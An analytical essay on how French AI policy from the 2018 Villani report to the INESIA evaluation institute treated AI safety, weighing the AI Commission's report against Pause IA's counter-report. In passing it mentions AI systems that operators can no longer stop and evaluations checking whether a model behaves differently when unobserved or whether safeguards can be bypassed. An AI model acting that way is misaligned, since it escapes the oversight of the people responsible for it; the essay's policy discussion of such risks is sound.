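French officials have written a good deal about the risks of AI since 2018, usually under the headings of ethics and trust. The risks they had in mind were mostly biased decisions, opaque algorithms and unreliable products. Critics who say the strategy neglected AI safety worry more about rare but much larger harms that testing recruitment software for bias would not prevent, such as terrorists using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop.

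### The ethics chapter of the Villani report

The Villani mission based its ethics chapter on five principles. The first, in the online English edition (AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*), is that autonomous systems need to be more transparent and easier to audit. The others concern rights over data, legal liability, the duties of designers and public debate.

Much of the chapter is about "black boxes", meaning algorithms whose results nobody can properly explain. The mission feared that these would build existing discrimination into decisions about health care, banking and housing. According to AI for Humanity's *The Report in 10 Pages*, the mission's proposed public auditors would inspect these algorithms for independent regulators and for the Défenseur des droits, the official who handles discrimination complaints. The mission also found that engineering schools taught almost no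 ethics.

The mission discussed human control only as control over particular decisions. It wanted a procedure, set in advance, that would always make a human responsible for what a system does. It also asked whether people should keep making some decisions even though they make mistakes.

The mission came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in its pages on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In the AI for Humanity edition, it warned that anyone with a grounding in AI could use civilian software to build weapons. It suggested a permanent observatory, modelled on the one for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The chapter does not cover AI that helps people make such weapons or attack computer networks, or advanced systems that escape human control.

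The mission could have known about these problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities, had listed ways in which AI systems might pursue the wrong goal. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by a group that included Oxford and Cambridge researchers, appeared only in February 2018, when the mission had about two weeks left.

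But few officials treated the subject as urgent. The White House had considered superintelligent AI in 2016 and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. In the title of their report for the French parliament, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) had called for AI to be "demystified". Villani admits in his foreword that as a young mathematician he had deeply underestimated the impact of AI. A page on long-term risks and a small research grant would have taken little effort or money, but leaving them out was normal in 2018.

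### Confiance.ai

The first phase did fund work on the safety of industrial AI. One of its two "grand challenges" was to make AI reliable enough to certify. The main programme for this, Confiance.ai, began in 2021. There, companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales worked with public research institutes on AI for critical systems, whose failure can kill people or shut down a factory.

Confiance.ai developed methods and software for steps like those engineers take when they put AI into a train. They first define the conditions in which the AI must work, such as speed, light and weather. They then check that the training data covers those conditions and test how much small disturbances in the camera image change the result. Once the train is running, they monitor the system for signs that conditions have changed.

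The approach depends on knowing what the system is for. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list its conditions of use, because users can ask it for almost anything and some of its abilities become apparent only after training. Evaluators therefore look for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, and check whether users can get round the safeguards, since even a very reliable model can be dangerous if misused. They may also test whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.

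The Cour des comptes considers France's progress on trustworthy AI real and significant. This assessment is credible for industrial systems, despite the poor tracking of the grand challenges. It provides little evidence of progress on general-purpose models, for which the strategy's first phase had no comparable programme.

### What the AI Commission wrote about risk

By March 2024, ChatGPT had been out for sixteen months and Britain had hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission observed that arguments about existential risk had prevailed there. France had instead promoted a view that recognised the risks but also stressed the benefits. The Commission thought this position could help countries agree, so the low priority it gave to catastrophic risk was deliberate.

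The Commission said that people should not fear AI but should be vigilant. It wrote that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity", and recalled the old fear that the speed of trains would blind passengers. It also acknowledged that some fears about earlier technologies had been justified.

The Commission saw no sign that AI would permanently shift the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided the defenders adopted it too. It also said that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search does. Its only source for this second claim was a RAND Corporation study of biological attacks, which does not show whether the claim is true of chemical weapons. The study also tested models from 2023, and later models might give different results.

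The Commission supported open models, which anyone can download and change. It accepted that people could misuse them, but argued that openness also helps others find faults and build countermeasures. This works well for ordinary software, but the argument is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability, because a developer who discovers the problem after release cannot take back the copies.

The Commission's most ambitious safety proposal was a World AI Organization, founded by treaty, with the power to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits. States would share control equally with researchers, companies and other groups. The Commission counted about fifty existing international initiatives, none of which could impose anything. It wanted France to use the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to found the organization, but the summit ended without doing so. The summit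 did launch Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects, which resembles another of the Commission's ideas.

### Pause IA's counter-report

Pause IA, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, responded to the Commission's report with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France*. Volunteers wrote it and 14 experts reviewed it. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, and UGICT-CGT, a union of engineers, managers and technicians, also criticised the Commission's report.

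The most sweeping of Pause IA's seven criticisms, the "total absence" of AI safety, is wrong if taken literally. The Commission's table of risks includes biosecurity, cyberterrorism and "critical emergent behavior", though the surrounding text doesn't explain the last term. The Commission called existential threats hypothetical but considered it essential for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new risks early. It also discussed red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

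Pause IA's complaint is stronger if it is about what the Commission did with these ideas. The Commission's remedies mostly dealt with the reliability and fairness of ordinary products, such as X-ray machines and recruitment software. It wanted existing regulators to supervise AI in the markets they knew, and opposed giving the whole job to a single French "AI Safety Office".

Spreading the work among regulators makes sense for X-ray machines, which a medical regulator understands best. No French regulator was an obvious choice to oversee a model that can do many different tasks, although the European Union had just set up an AI Office to deal with such models. Spreading the work also requires well-funded regulators. In its opinion on the 2026 budget, the Sénat warned that limited resources could hamper the regulation of AI, particularly at the data protection authority and the media regulator.

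Pause IA also accused the Commission of silence on safety research. The Commission did mention a few open research problems, such as making a model "forget" information from its training. But none of its 25 recommendations sets aside money for safety research, and it estimated that its recommendation on evaluation would cost 15 million euros over five years. That is about 0.05% of the whole plan's cost, and less than the 20 million it wanted for teaching AI to people in creative professions. A small share is not surprising, since testing is much cheaper than making chips, but 3 million euros a year would pay for about 30 specialists at 100,000 euros each, with nothing left for computing power.

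The charge that the Commission did not anticipate future capabilities is only partly fair. The Commission devoted a short chapter to AI "smarter than us" and expected machines to gradually overtake people in more and more areas, though it did not explain why the change would be gradual. The chapter described the dangers of manipulation, displaced workers and concentrated power, but not loss of control. It ended without a recommendation.

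Pause IA is right that the Commission confused two open letters. The text of the Commission's report describes a May 2023 statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the footnote cites a March 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Commission also counted 60 signatories, far too few for either letter. The mistake affects no recommendation, but it suggests that the people who checked the page did not know the safety debate well. On the same page, the Commission reported that 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, but did not discuss the case for one.

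The Commission had no member known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. Nozha Boujemaa had worked on responsible AI and algorithmic transparency, which are closer to the Villani report's concerns. Several members had ties to companies that build general-purpose models. They included Mensch of Mistral, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Yann Le Cun of Meta, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Le Cun had publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

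People who work for AI companies can recognize these risks, and the heads of several AI companies had signed the extinction statement. But a safety researcher on the Commission would probably have noticed the confusion over the letters and questioned the RAND study more closely.

### How Bouverot and Aghion defended their approach

According to the Assemblée nationale, Bouverot told members at the March 2024 hearing that society had recognised some risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. She described the Commission's attitude as "reasoned optimism". Asked about deepfakes, she pointed to watermarks for AI-generated videos, penalties for fraudulent uses and public education from nursery school onwards. She also wanted independent research into the risks of AI, and mentioned a new institute on AI and society at two Paris universities.

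Nobody at the hearing raised loss of control or biological weapons. Members asked about topics including jobs, the French language, energy and rural areas. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired the session, hoped for less science fiction and more action. Later that year, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin wrote in a report for the same parliamentary office that science fiction helps explain why AI arouses excessive hopes and fears that are "not always justified". The Commission was evidently much closer to mainstream political opinion in France than Pause IA was.

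Both chairs admitted that they had not covered the environment as fully as it deserved. They made no similar admission about safety, but nobody asked them about it.

### INESIA

In January 2025 the government went further on evaluation than the Commission had proposed by announcing INESIA, a national institute to evaluate AI models and study their risks to national security. It is a network of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and Inria. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat directs it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

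The state programmed 36 million euros for INESIA, more than twice what the Commission had wanted for evaluation. According to the Cour des comptes, the state had committed none of this money by 30 June 2025. That is weak evidence of neglect, because only five months had passed since the announcement, and even the fastest schemes of the second phase took six. But the budget was modest by foreign standards. Britain had given 100 million pounds in 2023 to the task force that became its AI safety institute.

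The state also planned to add few staff. In the 2026 budget, the defence and security secretariat was due to gain 18 posts, according to the Sénat, while other offices under the same budget heading lost 25. The secretariat also handles cyber defence and the protection of state secrets, so INESIA could expect only some of the 18. Its partner bodies can lend it specialists, but they have other work too. In 2025, France took part in joint tests of AI agents with institutes from Britain, Japan, Singapore and other countries.

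The Cour does not regard safety as one of the strategy's main gaps. It listed five critical challenges that the state had not covered enough: training, adoption by companies, data, chips and related technologies, and public services. It placed trust and safety among the successes that the state should build on, and one of its ten recommendations concerns the subject. It also called the Paris summit a success and gave France some credit for getting international bodies to take up the governance of AI. But the Cour mostly judged the strategy against the needs of research, the economy and public services, and did not set out to measure whether France was ready for an AI catastrophe.

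### Does catastrophic risk belong in an industrial strategy?

Defenders of the strategy can object that a policy for research and industry need not cover every danger of the technology. A plan to expand the chemical industry does not usually include measures against chemical weapons. France has armed forces and a cybersecurity agency to deal with such threats, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models. In 2018, no French company was building anything that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

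This objection is less convincing for the later phases. From 2023, the state helped French companies build general-purpose models, the kind of system that worries the critics most. A government that helps pay for a technology has good reason to test it, and the Commission accepted this when it called evaluation essential. Money was not a serious obstacle, since INESIA's whole budget is about 3% of what the state planned to spend on the second phase.

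Events since 2024 have made the Commission's calm about cyberattacks look premature. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) warns that AI could change cyber risks faster than even the best-resourced governments can easily track. It cites tests in which national AI safety institutes measure the length of the cyber tasks that advanced models can complete on their own. The Forum also thinks AI could be at least as useful for defence as for attack, but not by default. The Commission had correctly attached much the same condition to its own forecast, but its plan did little to make sure that defenders would keep up.

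The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make such weapons. Developers no longer assume that a chatbot adds nothing to an online search, though the Commission may still have been right about the models of early 2024.

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind that Pause IA fears, and the Commission's statement about the end of humanity was explicitly about the systems of its day. The Commission's belief that progress would be gradual has been a less useful guide to policy, because gradual progress can still be too fast for a state that takes years to launch a programme. According to the Assemblée nationale, the parliamentary office opened another hearing on AI in April 2026 by remarking that AI's extraordinary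 advances can make people dizzy. The opening remarks mentioned fears about jobs, the environment and copyright.
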